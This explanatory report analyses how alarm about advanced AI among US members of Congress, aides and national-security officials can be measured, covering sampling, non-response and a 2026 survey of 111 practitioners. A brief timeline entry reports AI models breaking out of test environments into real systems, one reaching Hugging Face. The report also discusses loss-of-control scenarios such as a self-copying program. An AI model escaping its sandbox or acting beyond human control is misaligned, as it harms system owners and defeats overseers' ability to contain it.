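# How many US policymakers and national-security officials are alarmed about advanced AI, and how this can be measured

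## Who is being measured, and what counts as alarm

Members of Congress, their aides, and officials in the defence and intelligence agencies and the White House decide how the US government deals with advanced AI. Advanced AI here means the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would have roughly human-level ability across all domains, and superintelligence, which would far exceed it. Some of the people who build these systems believe the systems could cause human extinction. If many officials came to agree, or to fear some other danger from AI as much, laws and budgets would probably change, so it is useful to know how many are already this alarmed.

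The public record does not include a count of alarmed policymakers. In September 2026, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action after an AI researcher's public warning, as Solender reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong." These facts can't be turned into a percentage, because the members who made no such call may have agreed, disagreed or not considered the question, and it is unclear how many colleagues share the anonymous Democrat's doubts.

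### The people

Congress is easy to count because its members' names are public. The Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025) puts the full membership at 541: 100 senators, 435 representatives from the states, and six delegates and commissioners from Washington, DC and the territories, who cannot vote on the final passage of bills. That leaves 535 voting seats, a few of which are usually empty (four in August 2025). A headcount from one Congress is out of date in the next because the membership changes. At the start of 2025, 62 House members and 12 senators had just won their first election to their chamber.

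Aides are harder to count because the total depends on who qualifies as an aide. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, an article on a website for congressional staff, gives a round figure of more than 12,000. Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, counted 9,247 people working for the House in 2023, and Petersen and Wolanin (2023), in *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022*, counted 6,019 working for the Senate in 2022, for a total of about 15,300. Without the chambers' administrative staff, the total is about 13,600, of whom roughly 9,000 work in Washington and the rest in state and district offices.

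Very few of them handle defence or intelligence full time. The House Armed Services Committee had 56 aides in 2023. In 2022, the Senate Armed Services Committee had 52 and the Senate intelligence committee had 42. A hundred replies would cover two-thirds of these 150 people, but less than 1% of the full 15,300.

The Pentagon's civilian workforce is too broad a group to be useful for measuring what "defence officials" think of superintelligence. The department had 771,171 civilian employees in September 2025, according to *Civilian Workforce* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. That total includes nearly 14,000 people in the agency that runs schools for military families and more than 10,000 in the one that runs grocery shops on bases. A much narrower group is the 848 generals and admirals on active duty that month, 36 of them with four stars, tabulated in the Congressional Research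 Service's *Statutory Framework for Congressional Management of DOD General and Flag Officers* (2026). The civilian planners and analysts who would work on AI policy fall somewhere between these extremes, and a researcher would have to decide office by office whom to include.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Intelligence Community* lists 18 organisations, but the government classifies even the precise size of their workforces, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026). The same article reports that the Office of the Director, which oversees the others, was down to little more than half of the roughly 2,000 employees it had in January 2025.

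The White House is small by comparison, with 411 staff in July 2026, according to Ballotpedia's *Trump White House has 411 employees, according to annual report* (2026). The National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president, had 350 staff before a reorganisation meant to halve that number, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025).

Researchers rely on former officials because they are easier to reach than serving ones and freer to talk. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 "national security practitioners", ranging from former under secretaries to retired generals and admirals, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). No roster of former officials exists, and their number has been growing fast. GAO reports that the Pentagon alone approved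 about 53,200 deferred resignations in 2025. People who left this way may well hold different views from those who stayed.

### Three concerns

"Alarmed about AI" can mean at least three things. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026), an agency report carried by the South African broadcaster, describes politicians voicing all three within days of each other in September 2026.

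Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, demanded a classified briefing that would cover AI-enabled cyberattacks on US infrastructure. This is a misuse concern, the fear that hostile states, criminals or terrorists will use AI to do harm. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". This is a race concern, the fear that a rival will overtake the United States in AI. Ted Lieu, a House Democrat, said that people must be able to turn off AI systems "that go rogue". This is a loss-of-control concern, the fear that AI systems will act outside human control and, in the extreme case, cause a catastrophe.

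One statement can express more than one concern, and anyone sorting statements has to record every concern. Schumer also wanted the briefing to cover Chinese access to advanced chips. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an announcement by the AI company Anthropic, warned of severe consequences if the hacking skills of the company's new model spread to people who would not use them safely. It also said that the US and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology".

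Counting the three together would be misleading because they point towards different policies. Johnson cited the race with China as a reason against emergency regulation. In the same week, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced systems. A tally of "politicians worried about AI" would include both men, but readers couldn't tell from the total how either would vote.

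Karen Doyle, a hypothetical deputy assistant secretary of defense, follows Chinese chip production closely and thinks a lead in AI could decide a war over Taiwan. She accepts that criminals and foreign spies will use AI for hacking, but sees this as a routine problem that cyber-defence teams have under control. She thinks the idea of AI escaping human control is science fiction. She would tell a pollster that advanced AI worries her very much, but also that nothing could be more dangerous than AI companies slowing down.

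### Four parts of alarm

Even within a single concern, alarm is a bundle of separate beliefs, and people can hold some without the others.

The easiest form of alarm to express is belief that the danger is real, because agreeing commits a respondent to nothing. "Real" can also mean anything from near-certainty to one chance in a thousand. A good question therefore asks for a probability, or at least describes the outcome in enough detail that everyone who says yes is agreeing to the same thing.

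Expected timing matters because officials work to short time horizons, and one who expects trouble in 2060 can leave it to a successor. Jacob Coxon, the researcher behind the September warning, wrote that AI's builders believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade" (quoted by Solender). A reader who accepted the danger but not the date would have much less reason to act in 2026.

The next part of alarm is how AI ranks against other threats. Political scientists use the word salience for how high an issue stands among all those competing for a person's attention. Survey results on this depend heavily on how the question is asked. If people rate each threat from "not serious" to "very serious", they can call ten threats very serious, but if they must choose their top three, they can include AI only by leaving out a threat such as China, Russia, terrorism or a pandemic.

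The last sign of alarm is willingness to act. A member of Congress can say "we must act" in an interview and then move on to other business. Spending staff time on a bill, or defying party leaders to get it a vote, reveals more about the member's priorities because it uses time, money or political capital that could have gone elsewhere.

A person who is alarmed in the full sense holds all four beliefs: that the danger is serious, that it is near, that it therefore ranks among the top threats, and that it therefore needs urgent action. Doyle's answers might look like this.

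| Concern | Is the danger real? | When? | Rank among threats | Would she act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Yes | Already here | About tenth | Leaves it to others |
| Race | Yes | Within three years | Second | Already moving budget towards it |
| Loss of control | Doubts it | Not in her lifetime | Unranked | No |

She is alarmed only about the race. A survey with one question on AI would have filled in just one of these twelve cells, and readers would have had to guess which one.

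### From people to a percentage

The share of people who are alarmed is the number who meet some test for alarm, divided by the number in the group being measured. Changing the group, the concern or the test can change that share, even if nobody changes their mind.

Suppose that 200 aides answer questions about loss of control. Of these, 150 think the danger is real, 90 expect it within ten years, 80 would back urgent action and 30 rank it among their top three threats. A journalist could truthfully report 75, 45, 40 or 15 percent. If being alarmed means meeting all four criteria, at most 15 percent are alarmed, because only 30 aides meet the last one. The share could even be zero, because those 30 may not be among the aides who expect the danger within ten years or would back urgent action. Measuring the overlap requires each aide's answers, which is a good reason for researchers to publish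 them in anonymous form. If the last criterion had been "top ten threats" instead of "top three", the maximum share would probably have been a good deal higher.

Those figures describe 200 aides. To generalize to all aides, a researcher needs a sampling frame, a list from which to draw names. Such lists can be flawed. Neither chamber publishes an authoritative count of its staff, so Petersen used the House telephone directory, which may omit some people, include others who have left, and list a few twice. For the years up to 2019, Petersen chose 45 members' offices at random, counted the staff in each, and multiplied the average by the number of offices. Random selection makes that average a reasonable estimate for all offices. The 45 offices quickest to return a call might have had more staff than most, which would have made the estimate too high.

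Most research on officials' views of AI uses a convenience sample, made up of people the researcher could reach, such as contacts, conference guests or newsletter subscribers. Their answers can show what some officials think and why, but cannot be used to estimate what share of any wider group holds those views. GAO observes this limit in its own work. When it examined 14 parts of the Pentagon because they had planned the largest civilian job cuts, it called them a "nongeneralizable sample", meaning that the findings apply to those 14 and not to the other 26 it had looked at.

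Even a random sample can be skewed by non-response, when some of the people who receive the questions don't answer. HillFaith reported that 86 percent of "all responding staffers" wanted the government, not private industry, to regulate AI, but it didn't report how many staffers were asked or how many responded. If staffers with strong views on AI were more likely to reply, the figure overrepresents their views.

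People who do answer may adjust what they say to look good to the person asking or to anyone who might find out. Survey researchers call this social desirability bias, and in 2026 it could have led people to overstate or understate their alarm about AI. A representative with anxious voters had a reason to sound more worried than he was. eNCA reports that President Trump posted in mid-September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, which gave serving officials a reason to sound less worried. Anonymity weakens both pressures, though probably not completely for someone with a security clearance and a career to protect.

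A selection effect is the distortion that results when the people a researcher observes differ from the people the researcher wants to know about. Convenience samples and non-response both cause it, and so do politicians' choices about what to discuss publicly. Senators who worry about AI are more likely to give speeches about it than senators who never think about it, so a sample of those speeches over-represents the worried ones.

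### What to do about missing answers

There is a simple way to stop silence from passing as agreement. Count everyone in the group, and work out the share twice, once as if all the missing people would have said no and once as if they would all have said yes:

- lowest possible share = yes ÷ total
- highest possible share = (yes + missing) ÷ total

Suppose 60 of the 535 voting members of Congress have publicly called advanced AI a top threat, 20 have said it is not one, and 455 have said nothing either way. Among the 80 on record, 75 percent are alarmed. For Congress as a whole, the share could be anywhere from 11 percent (60 ÷ 535) to 96 percent (515 ÷ 535). The gap between these bounds always equals the share of members who have taken no public position, here 85 percentage points, so reading the 80 statements more closely cannot narrow it. Showing from public statements alone that most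 of Congress is alarmed would require at least 268 members on record as alarmed.

Surveys are little better when few people reply. If a researcher picks 1,000 aides at random and 70 of the 100 who answer say yes, the usual report would be "70 percent, plus or minus 9 points". That margin covers only random sampling error. Depending on how the 900 who did not reply would have answered, the share of all 1,000 who would say yes could be anywhere from 7 to 97 percent.

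Neither extreme is plausible. A researcher can narrow the range by assuming, for instance, that silent Democrats resemble outspoken ones, which may be sensible. The rule is useful because it separates what people said from what the researcher assumes about the rest. But it requires a known total, and there is none for "national security practitioners". It also treats every yes as sincere, so it doesn't correct for people who shade their answers.

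### The events of 2026

The date of an answer matters as much as its wording. An aide who filled in a questionnaire in March 2026 had seen none of the following.

- 7 April: Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. It withheld the model from general release and gave access to a group of partners, most of them large technology companies, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their systems.
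- July to September: AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests. In the best-known case, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, dates that attack to July. Anthropic reported similar incidents of its own.
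- 8 September: Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on the social network X and accused the industry of underestimating what it was building, as MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) recounts. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the audience for the posts at 100 million people. The Institute for Security and Technology had published its survey of practitioners six days earlier, so none of its respondents had read them.
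- 29 September: President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of every kind, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so from this date an official who uses the phrase may mean nothing more than a chatbot.
- 3 November: Americans voted in the midterm elections, for every seat in the House and about a third of the Senate. Many of the members who spoke about AI in September and October were candidates at the time, and the winners take their seats in January 2027.

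## The 2026 survey of 111 national-security practitioners

Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people with US national-security experience answered a long questionnaire about AI that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ran for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. Most respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but a majority put the chance of human extinction below 1 percent. Nearly all of them had already worked on AI policy in some way, so their answers are a poor guide to what the average official thinks.

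### How IST ran the survey

IST announced the project, the AI Risk Barometer, in October 2025. The inspiration was Arthur Compton, a physicist who in 1942 had to estimate the odds that the first atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere, and then decide whether to go ahead. IST wanted similar estimates for AI, covering how likely officials think a catastrophe is and how much risk they would accept in return for the benefits.

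The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns on AI risk, funded the project and was a partner in it. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025), FLI's Hamza Chaudhry spoke of the need to "align policy with the scale of the risks ahead". In the same month, FLI published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. IST began writing the survey questions about three months later.

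A funder with a cause can bias a survey without changing the answers, by influencing the choice of questions or by discouraging people who dislike the cause from taking part. I expect the funding somewhat biased who agreed to take part, but there are reasons to doubt that the effect was large.

IST's policy is that funders do not determine its conclusions. Two of the report's four authors came from the Forecasting Research Institute, a separate group that also advised on the questions. A campaign against superintelligence would not have chosen several of the results, such as the low estimates of extinction.

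Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sent 350 invitations through professional networks and asked participants to suggest other people. They offered $150 for completing a task that took 30 to 50 minutes. Of the 111 people who completed it, 95 used an online form and 16 answered in an interview. If the 350 invitations include those sent to people whom participants suggested, about 32 percent of those invited took part. IST did not publish a comparison of the people who took part and those who did not.

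Everyone answered questions about their background, AI's risks and timelines, warfare, and policy. People with relevant expertise could also answer sections on cybersecurity (42 did), nuclear weapons (42), and chemical and biological weapons (25). Each percentage is a share of the people who gave a valid answer to that question, who may number fewer than 111.

The survey opened just after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and closed just before the attack on Hugging Face, as Tkeshelashvili noted in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), an edited record of the launch event. In the press release from the Institute for Security and Technology, she said she was sure that the summer's incidents would have influenced the results. Presumably they would have made respondents more worried about losing control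 of AI, though nobody has repeated the survey to check.

### Who answered

About 97 of the 111 respondents (87 percent) worked or had worked for the US government, typically for ten years. The rest were academics, technologists and other outside experts. Of those with government experience, 47 percent had worked at the Pentagon, 36 percent at the State Department, 33 percent in the Executive Office of the President and 21 percent in the intelligence agencies. Many had worked in more than one. IST gives a single figure for serving and former officials, so readers can't tell how many still had a say in policy.

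Only 17 percent of those with government experience, or about 16 people, had worked in or for Congress. That category combines members, their aides and the staff of support agencies such as the Congressional Research Service. IST did not report their answers separately, and 16 people would be too few to say much about Congress as a whole, so the survey is evidence about the executive branch and the experts around it.

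Among respondents, 93 percent had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 percent analysed AI's risks and opportunities as part of their job. Officials who never think about AI had little chance of being invited. This probably makes the sample more alarmed than officials in general, because people who consider a technology unimportant seldom choose to work on it. On some questions, though, the sample could be less alarmed. Several respondents emphasised how often current AI systems make mistakes, and people who rarely use these systems may be more easily impressed.

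IST's leaders regard the sample's expertise as its main strength. Philip Reiner, the chief executive, said at the launch that the respondents work with the technology and have to make decisions about it. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute said that her organisation had found this group very hard to reach, and that many respondents were still serving. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues add that such people write threat assessments and would be among the first to act on a warning.

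This is a good reason to care what the 111 think. A random sample of the Pentagon's civilian workforce would be a waste of money for learning how the officials who handle AI policy see the subject. But the argument does not help anyone estimate what share of all national-security officials are alarmed. In the report's foreword, Reiner and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, write that they chose the sample size to ensure that the group was "not overly biased in either direction". But inviting more people from the same networks only makes the result more stable and does not reduce the bias.

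Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call the group a convenience sample that probably over-represents people who see AI as an important issue. They also note that everyone saw the answer options in the same order, which may have favoured options near the top of each list. If misuse came first among the threats, for example, its score may be somewhat too high. Multiple-choice questions may also have hidden some of the nuance in people's views.

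The researchers also worry that the 16 people who answered in interviews may have given more socially acceptable answers, but think this made little difference overall. That is right for the lopsided results, because 16 people are 14 percent of the sample and could not have moved any full-sample percentage by more than about 14 points. But they could have reversed a close result, such as the split between respondents who leaned towards safety (32 percent) and towards speed (29 percent).

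### What worried them

IST asked respondents to rank their top three threats from AI to US national security. Seventy-two percent put adversarial misuse, such as using AI to make biological or cyber weapons, in their top three. Automated disinformation followed with 51 percent. Security flaws in AI systems tied with humans gradually ceding agency to AI, at 39 percent each.

The specialists were worried about misuse too. Of those who answered the cybersecurity section, 52 percent rated AI's ability to find and exploit software flaws a critical risk, and 57 percent expected AI to favour attackers over defenders. In the section on chemical and biological weapons, 33 percent thought AI was already making bioweapons meaningfully easier to develop, and another 37 percent expected this within two or three years. One panellist at the launch added these two figures together and wrongly said that 70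 percent believed it was already happening.

The race concern is harder to find in the results. Respondents ranked the erosion of US technological superiority by rival AI systems third among the risks of military AI. Fifty-four percent expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and only 7 percent expected it to reduce that risk. But fear of a war with China is different from fear of losing a race to China, and it can lead to the opposite policy, since an official who fears escalation may want both countries to slow down.

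Ceding agency, which 39 percent of respondents named as a threat, comes closest to a loss-of-control concern. In written comments, several respondents described a slow process in which people hand more and more work to AI, lose the skills to do it themselves and forget what they have handed over. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that 39 percent were "specifically concerned" about this, but the share who were concerned could be higher because respondents could name only three threats.

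Some of the fears don't fit any of the three concerns. When respondents ranked the risks of military AI, 62 percent included in their top three the risk that AI would speed up decisions too much for human commanders to follow. In the nuclear section, 62 percent chose faulty AI recommendations, and the same share chose automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily. People with these fears may doubt that AI is reliable enough for the job, rather than worry that it is too powerful to control.

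All these rankings compare threats from AI with each other. None of the report's findings or additional charts compares AI with terrorism, pandemics or a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, though the questionnaire, which IST did not print, may have included such a question. Karen Doyle, the hypothetical defence official, could have put misuse in her top three here while ranking it about tenth among all threats.

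IST's own summaries blur this difference. The report's heading for this result calls misuse "the number one threat to the U.S. national security", without the words "from AI", and the press release calls it the most important threat to national security. These lines are not evidence that officials rank AI above every other danger, and the survey provides almost no evidence on salience.

### How soon and how likely

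The respondents' median best guess for the arrival of AGI was 2032, and 80 percent expected it by 2035. The median for superintelligence was 2038, although 20 respondents said that AGI would never lead to it.

IST asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of AGI. The years should get later as the probability rises. Two people gave them in exactly the reverse order, and IST corrected this. Another 17 gave them in some other order that made no sense, so IST kept only their middle figure. Some of these experienced officials evidently found it hard to express beliefs as probabilities, which is a reason not to read too much into the exact figures elsewhere in the survey.

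The median respondent put the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years at 33 percent. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent and clustered towards the two ends, so few were near the median. IST's press release misreported the median as the share of respondents who expected the scenario, but it means that half of the respondents put the chance at 33 percent or higher. The summary figures imply that between a quarter and a half of respondents thought loss of control more likely than not, but they don't give the exact share.

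At the launch, Tkeshelashvili went further, saying respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control, though most were not. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* (DiMolfetta, 2026) was more accurate, since 87 percent of respondents had put the chance at 10 percent or higher.

It is also unclear what respondents took "outside human control" to mean. It could cover an AI agent that ignores a stop command for ten minutes until an engineer cuts the power. If so, the attack on Hugging Face arguably made the forecast come true soon after the survey closed, and the best answer would have been close to 100 percent. It could also mean that humanity permanently loses the ability to direct its most powerful machines. So a respondent who answered 75 percent with minor incidents in mind may have been less worried than one who answered 15 percent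 with a takeover in mind.

IST's press release describes the scenario as AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it". If respondents saw those words, brief escapes would not count, but a program that copied itself across the internet and that nobody could fully delete would count, even if it did little damage. Different interpretations of the question could explain the two clusters of answers, but so could real disagreement about the danger.

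The questions about catastrophe are clearer because they specify the harm. IST asked respondents how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. About 26 percent put the probability at 10 percent or more, and 40 percent put it at 5 percent or more. Most put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 percent.

These figures are much lower than those for loss of control, even though 2050 allows more than twice as much time. Many respondents must have thought that AI could operate outside human control without killing millions of people. They may have been thinking of minor incidents, or of a serious loss of control that people would survive.

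A respondent who chose a low probability, such as 5 percent, may still have been very worried. A 5 percent chance of 10 million deaths means an expected loss of 500,000 lives, which would justify a great deal of government effort.

### The 61 percent

IST's most prominent finding is that 61 percent of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. This figure comes from comparing each respondent's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 with the highest chance they thought society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI.

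Respondents differed widely on how much risk is acceptable. About 35 percent set the limit below 1 percent, 12 percent would accept a risk of 20 percent or more, and 24 percent were too uncertain to name a limit.

Only 56 people, about half the sample, gave a usable answer to both questions. The number of people in each group can be calculated from the percentages IST published.

| Estimated risk compared with own limit | People | Share of the 56 | Share of all 111 |
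|---|---|---|---|
| Higher range | 25 | 45% | 23% |
| Same range | 9 | 16% | 8% |
| Lower range | 22 | 39% | 20% |
| No comparison possible | 55 | – | 50% |

The 61 percent is therefore 34 people, or 31 percent of all 111 respondents. If all 55 people with a missing answer had also put the risk at or above their limit, the share would have been 80 percent, so the share for the full sample is between 31 and 80 percent. If the 350 invitations cover everyone IST approached, the range for that group is 10 to 94 percent.

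The uncertain respondents are a particular problem because there is no obvious way to guess what they would have said. A person may decline to name an acceptable risk of mass death because the question seems absurd, any number seems too high, or they have never thought about it.

The nine people in the "same range" row may not all put the risk at or above their limit, because respondents chose ranges such as "1 to under 5 percent", not exact numbers. Someone who picked that range twice might think the risk is 2 percent and the limit 4 percent. IST still counts all nine as "at or above" their limit. Among those who chose two different ranges, 25 put the risk above their limit and 22 put it below.

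IST words the result correctly in some places and incorrectly in others. The executive summary says "at or above" and notes that the figure applies only to those who answered both questions. But a later summary box says most of these people rated the risk "above their set threshold", and a chart heading in the appendix says the same of "most experts", although only 45 percent of the 56 did so. The discussion of key findings also says most experts believe the risk "right now" exceeds their limit, but the question was about the period up to 2050. The press release gives 61 percent without mentioning that the figure excludes half the sample.

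Even with perfect wording, the 61 percent figure would be an odd measure of alarm, because it depends on how much risk people tolerate as well as how much they expect. It includes someone who puts the risk at 2 percent and would accept no more than 0.5 percent, but not someone who puts it at 15 percent and would accept 20 percent, even though the second person thinks a catastrophe is far more likely. Comparing expected with acceptable risk can show whether people think the country is taking a risk they would refuse, which is the use IST had in mind with Compton.

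### What they disagreed about

Some respondents rejected the idea of AGI altogether. "I don't think AGI/ASI [artificial superintelligence] are useful constructs to inform policy," one wrote. Others suspected that companies define these terms to suit themselves and to attract investment. Such respondents have no good way to answer a question about when AGI will arrive, and any date they give is hard to interpret.

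One of these sceptics thought that the country was greatly overestimating the gains from current AI and also greatly underestimating its risks. A scale running from "sceptical" to "alarmed" could not represent this view, because the respondent was both.

Others disagreed about whether the national-security community was too frightened or not frightened enough. One complained that leaders' focus on risk was holding back innovation, while another saw AI becoming more dangerous sooner. Some wanted to concentrate on winning the competition with other countries, and others would have moved resources into arms control even if that meant weaker AI. Thirty-nine percent of respondents were confident that there would be reliable warning signs before AGI, and 39 percent were sceptical.

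It is hard to say how common most of the written opinions were. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues used large language models to help identify themes in more than 1,000 open-ended answers, then checked the themes by reading the answers. They counted how often some themes came up, but for others they give only terms such as "several" or "a vocal minority".

On the trade-off between speed and safety in AI development, 38 percent of respondents favoured a balance, 32 percent leaned towards safety or strongly prioritised it, and 29 percent did the same for speed. Reiner and Shanahan describe the group as tilted towards caution, but the three-point gap amounts to only three or four people. The tilt is clearer at the extremes, where 12 percent strongly prioritised safety and only 2 percent strongly prioritised speed. Respondents as a group were more cautious than the Pentagon's official AI strategy,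 which puts speed first.

Respondents supported specific limits on AI more than caution in general. Almost all of them (96 percent) wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 61 percent wanted the United States to pursue arms-control agreements on AI-enabled weapons. Only 10 percent would give priority to developing AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous. Respondents could support these limits without giving anything up, so their answers are weak evidence that they consider the issue urgent.

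Support for regulation was also overstated. IST's press release says that 93 percent of the cybersecurity group favoured "mandatory regulations", but in the full report, 93 percent favoured some kind of standard and 26 percent chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. The others preferred rules for individual sectors or a mixture of federal and sector rules. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reported this split accurately. Its article opened with the finding that slow responses and weak legal frameworks were the main obstacles to dealing with AI threats, while DiMolfetta's headline was about losing control. Both reports are fair, but they would give readers very different ideas of what officials fear.

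In the published totals, 80 percent expected AGI by 2035, 26 percent put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent or more, and 32 percent favoured safety over speed. The totals don't show how many respondents held all three views. If everyone answered all three questions, that share could be anything from zero to 26 percent. It could be calculated from the individual answers, which IST has invited other researchers to help analyse.

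## Surveys of congressional staff and other officials

IST's survey included only about 16 people who had worked in or for Congress. Other pollsters question congressional aides several times a year. In September 2023, 63 percent of the senior aides in one such poll said that laws to reduce AI's risks were important to the member they worked for. Most questions since then have been about which AI bills will pass or who should write the rules, so the answers are weak evidence of how alarmed aides are.

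### Who answers for Congress

The best documented of these polls is the Canvass, which the public affairs firm LSG runs online for Punchbowl News, an outlet that covers Congress. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass 2023* (2023) reports that LSG surveyed senior Capitol Hill aides in five months of that year and senior people on "K Street" in five others. "K Street" usually means lobbyists, but LSG also includes people from non-profits and think tanks.

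The Capitol Hill version of *The Canvass* anonymously surveys chiefs of staff, legislative directors, communications directors, press secretaries and staff directors who volunteer. In a December newsletter, Punchbowl News (2023) invited any senior aide reading it to sign up. Respondents are therefore a convenience sample of people who follow congressional news closely and are willing to answer questionnaires. The samples are also small. LSG had 146 respondents in June 2023, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2023), 118 in February 2024 and 85 in November 2025.

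Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025) reports that 41 of those 85 people worked in Democratic offices and 44 in Republican ones. About half had worked in Congress for at least ten years. Sixty percent were chiefs of staff or communications directors, and only 7 percent, or about six people, were staff directors, who usually head a committee's staff. Most committee specialists in defence and intelligence have other titles, so the survey probably misses nearly all of them.

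Pollsters have practical reasons to question congressional aides instead of members. Congress has only 535 voting members, they have little time, and an opponent could use a leaked answer against them in a campaign. A chief of staff has less to lose and usually knows how the member will vote. Aides' own opinions also matter because aides draft the bills and write the briefings.

LSG asks aides for their own opinions on some questions, such as who is winning the war in Ukraine. Other questions, including the one that produced the 63 percent figure, are about "the member of Congress you work for" and call for a proxy answer, a staff member's report of what the member thinks.

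### Concern and expected action in 2023

Between 5 and 22 September 2023, LSG asked congressional aides how important it was to their member that Congress prioritise legislation "to mitigate the potential risks" of AI development. The dates come from Marijuana Moment's *Just 13 Percent Of Top Capitol Hill Staffers Think Marijuana Banking Bill* (2023). The slides in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* show the answers by party but not the sample size.

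| | All | Democratic offices | Republican offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important to the member | 63% | 71% | 55% |
| Neither, or don't know | 23% | 22% | 23% |
| Unimportant to the member | 14% | 7% | 22% |
| AI regulation likely to pass in 2023 | 13% | 16% | 11% |

The last row comes from a separate question about what Congress would do. The 63 and 13 percent figures are compatible, because a member can want a law and know that it won't get a vote. Banking for the marijuana industry also scored 13 percent, although Marijuana Moment pointed out that more than 13 percent of members in each chamber were cosponsoring the bill. The highest score, 82 percent, went to a bill to renew the Federal Aviation Administration's authority. Congress had to pass that bill sooner or later, so its score doesn't show that members were more worried about aviation than about anything else.

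The 13 percent is therefore a sensible forecast, but it is almost no evidence of how worried anyone was. A reader who wants to measure alarm has to use the 63 percent, which has its own problems. "Potential risks" could mean faked election videos, lost jobs or biased hiring software as easily as a loss of control. The aides did not have to choose between this legislation and other bills, and could have called all of them important. LSG also did not ask when the danger would arrive or what the member would give up to deal with it.

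The 16-point gap between the parties is also uncertain. If about 70 aides from each party answered, random sampling error alone could move it by about 16 points in either direction. The aides who volunteered may also differ from other aides, and the margin of error doesn't account for that.

The share of all 535 voting members of Congress who considered AI legislation important could be anywhere from 17 to 90 percent. This range assumes that September's sample was as large as June's, that every respondent worked for a different voting member, and that "neither" and "don't know" count as no. Under these assumptions, 92 members considered AI legislation important, and the survey has no information about another 389.

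One table in Punchbowl News' year-end review seems to combine surveys of two different groups, so it could mislead anyone looking for a trend. It shows the share who thought AI regulation likely to pass falling from 21 percent in July 2023 to 13 percent in October and 8 percent in November. Judging by LSG's calendar, the July and October figures came from K Street and the November figure from congressional aides. Among aides alone, the share fell from 13 percent in September to 8 percent in November, when the year was nearly over.

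### How well aides speak for their members

Proxy answers are only useful if aides know what their members think. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill February 2024 Edition* (2024), 2 percent of aides didn't know whether their member supported a bipartisan tax package then before Congress, while 25 percent didn't know whether their member believed that future tax cuts should be offset to protect the budget. Aides apparently know their member's position on a pending bill much better than the member's general beliefs.

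A member's view of AI risk in 2023 was probably closer to a general belief, since few members had had to vote on it. On the AI question, LSG combined "neither" and "I don't know" into a single figure of 23 percent. Some of those aides may have worked for members who were indifferent, and others may not have known their member's view.

*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2019) gives another reason for caution about aides' judgement, though it tested something slightly different. It surveyed senior aides about what their members' constituents wanted and compared the answers with estimates of actual public opinion. The aides were systematically wrong and tended to assume that constituents shared their own views. Those who relied more on business and conservative groups for information had more distorted perceptions.

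Aides' proxy answers about their members are probably more accurate than their guesses about constituents, because aides talk to their members constantly and would risk losing their jobs if they kept getting a member's position wrong. On AI, though, aides may still project their own opinions onto their members, because many members have said little that would correct a wrong guess. An aide who has been reading about superintelligence could easily overestimate how much the member thinks about it.

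The February 2024 survey suggests that partisan hopes also influence aides' judgement. Ninety-eight percent of Democratic aides expected the Democratic candidate to win that year's presidential election, compared with 37 percent of Republican aides. This was a forecast about voters rather than a proxy answer, but the same aides answered both kinds of question.

Some of the confusion comes from how the results are reported. Punchbowl News's newsletter reported that 63 percent of Hill staffers "believe it's important" for Congress to pass legislation on AI risk, treating what aides had said about members as the aides' own opinion. Marijuana Moment noticed that a graphic promoting the September survey had the opposite error, presenting aides' forecasts as the views of "members of Congress".

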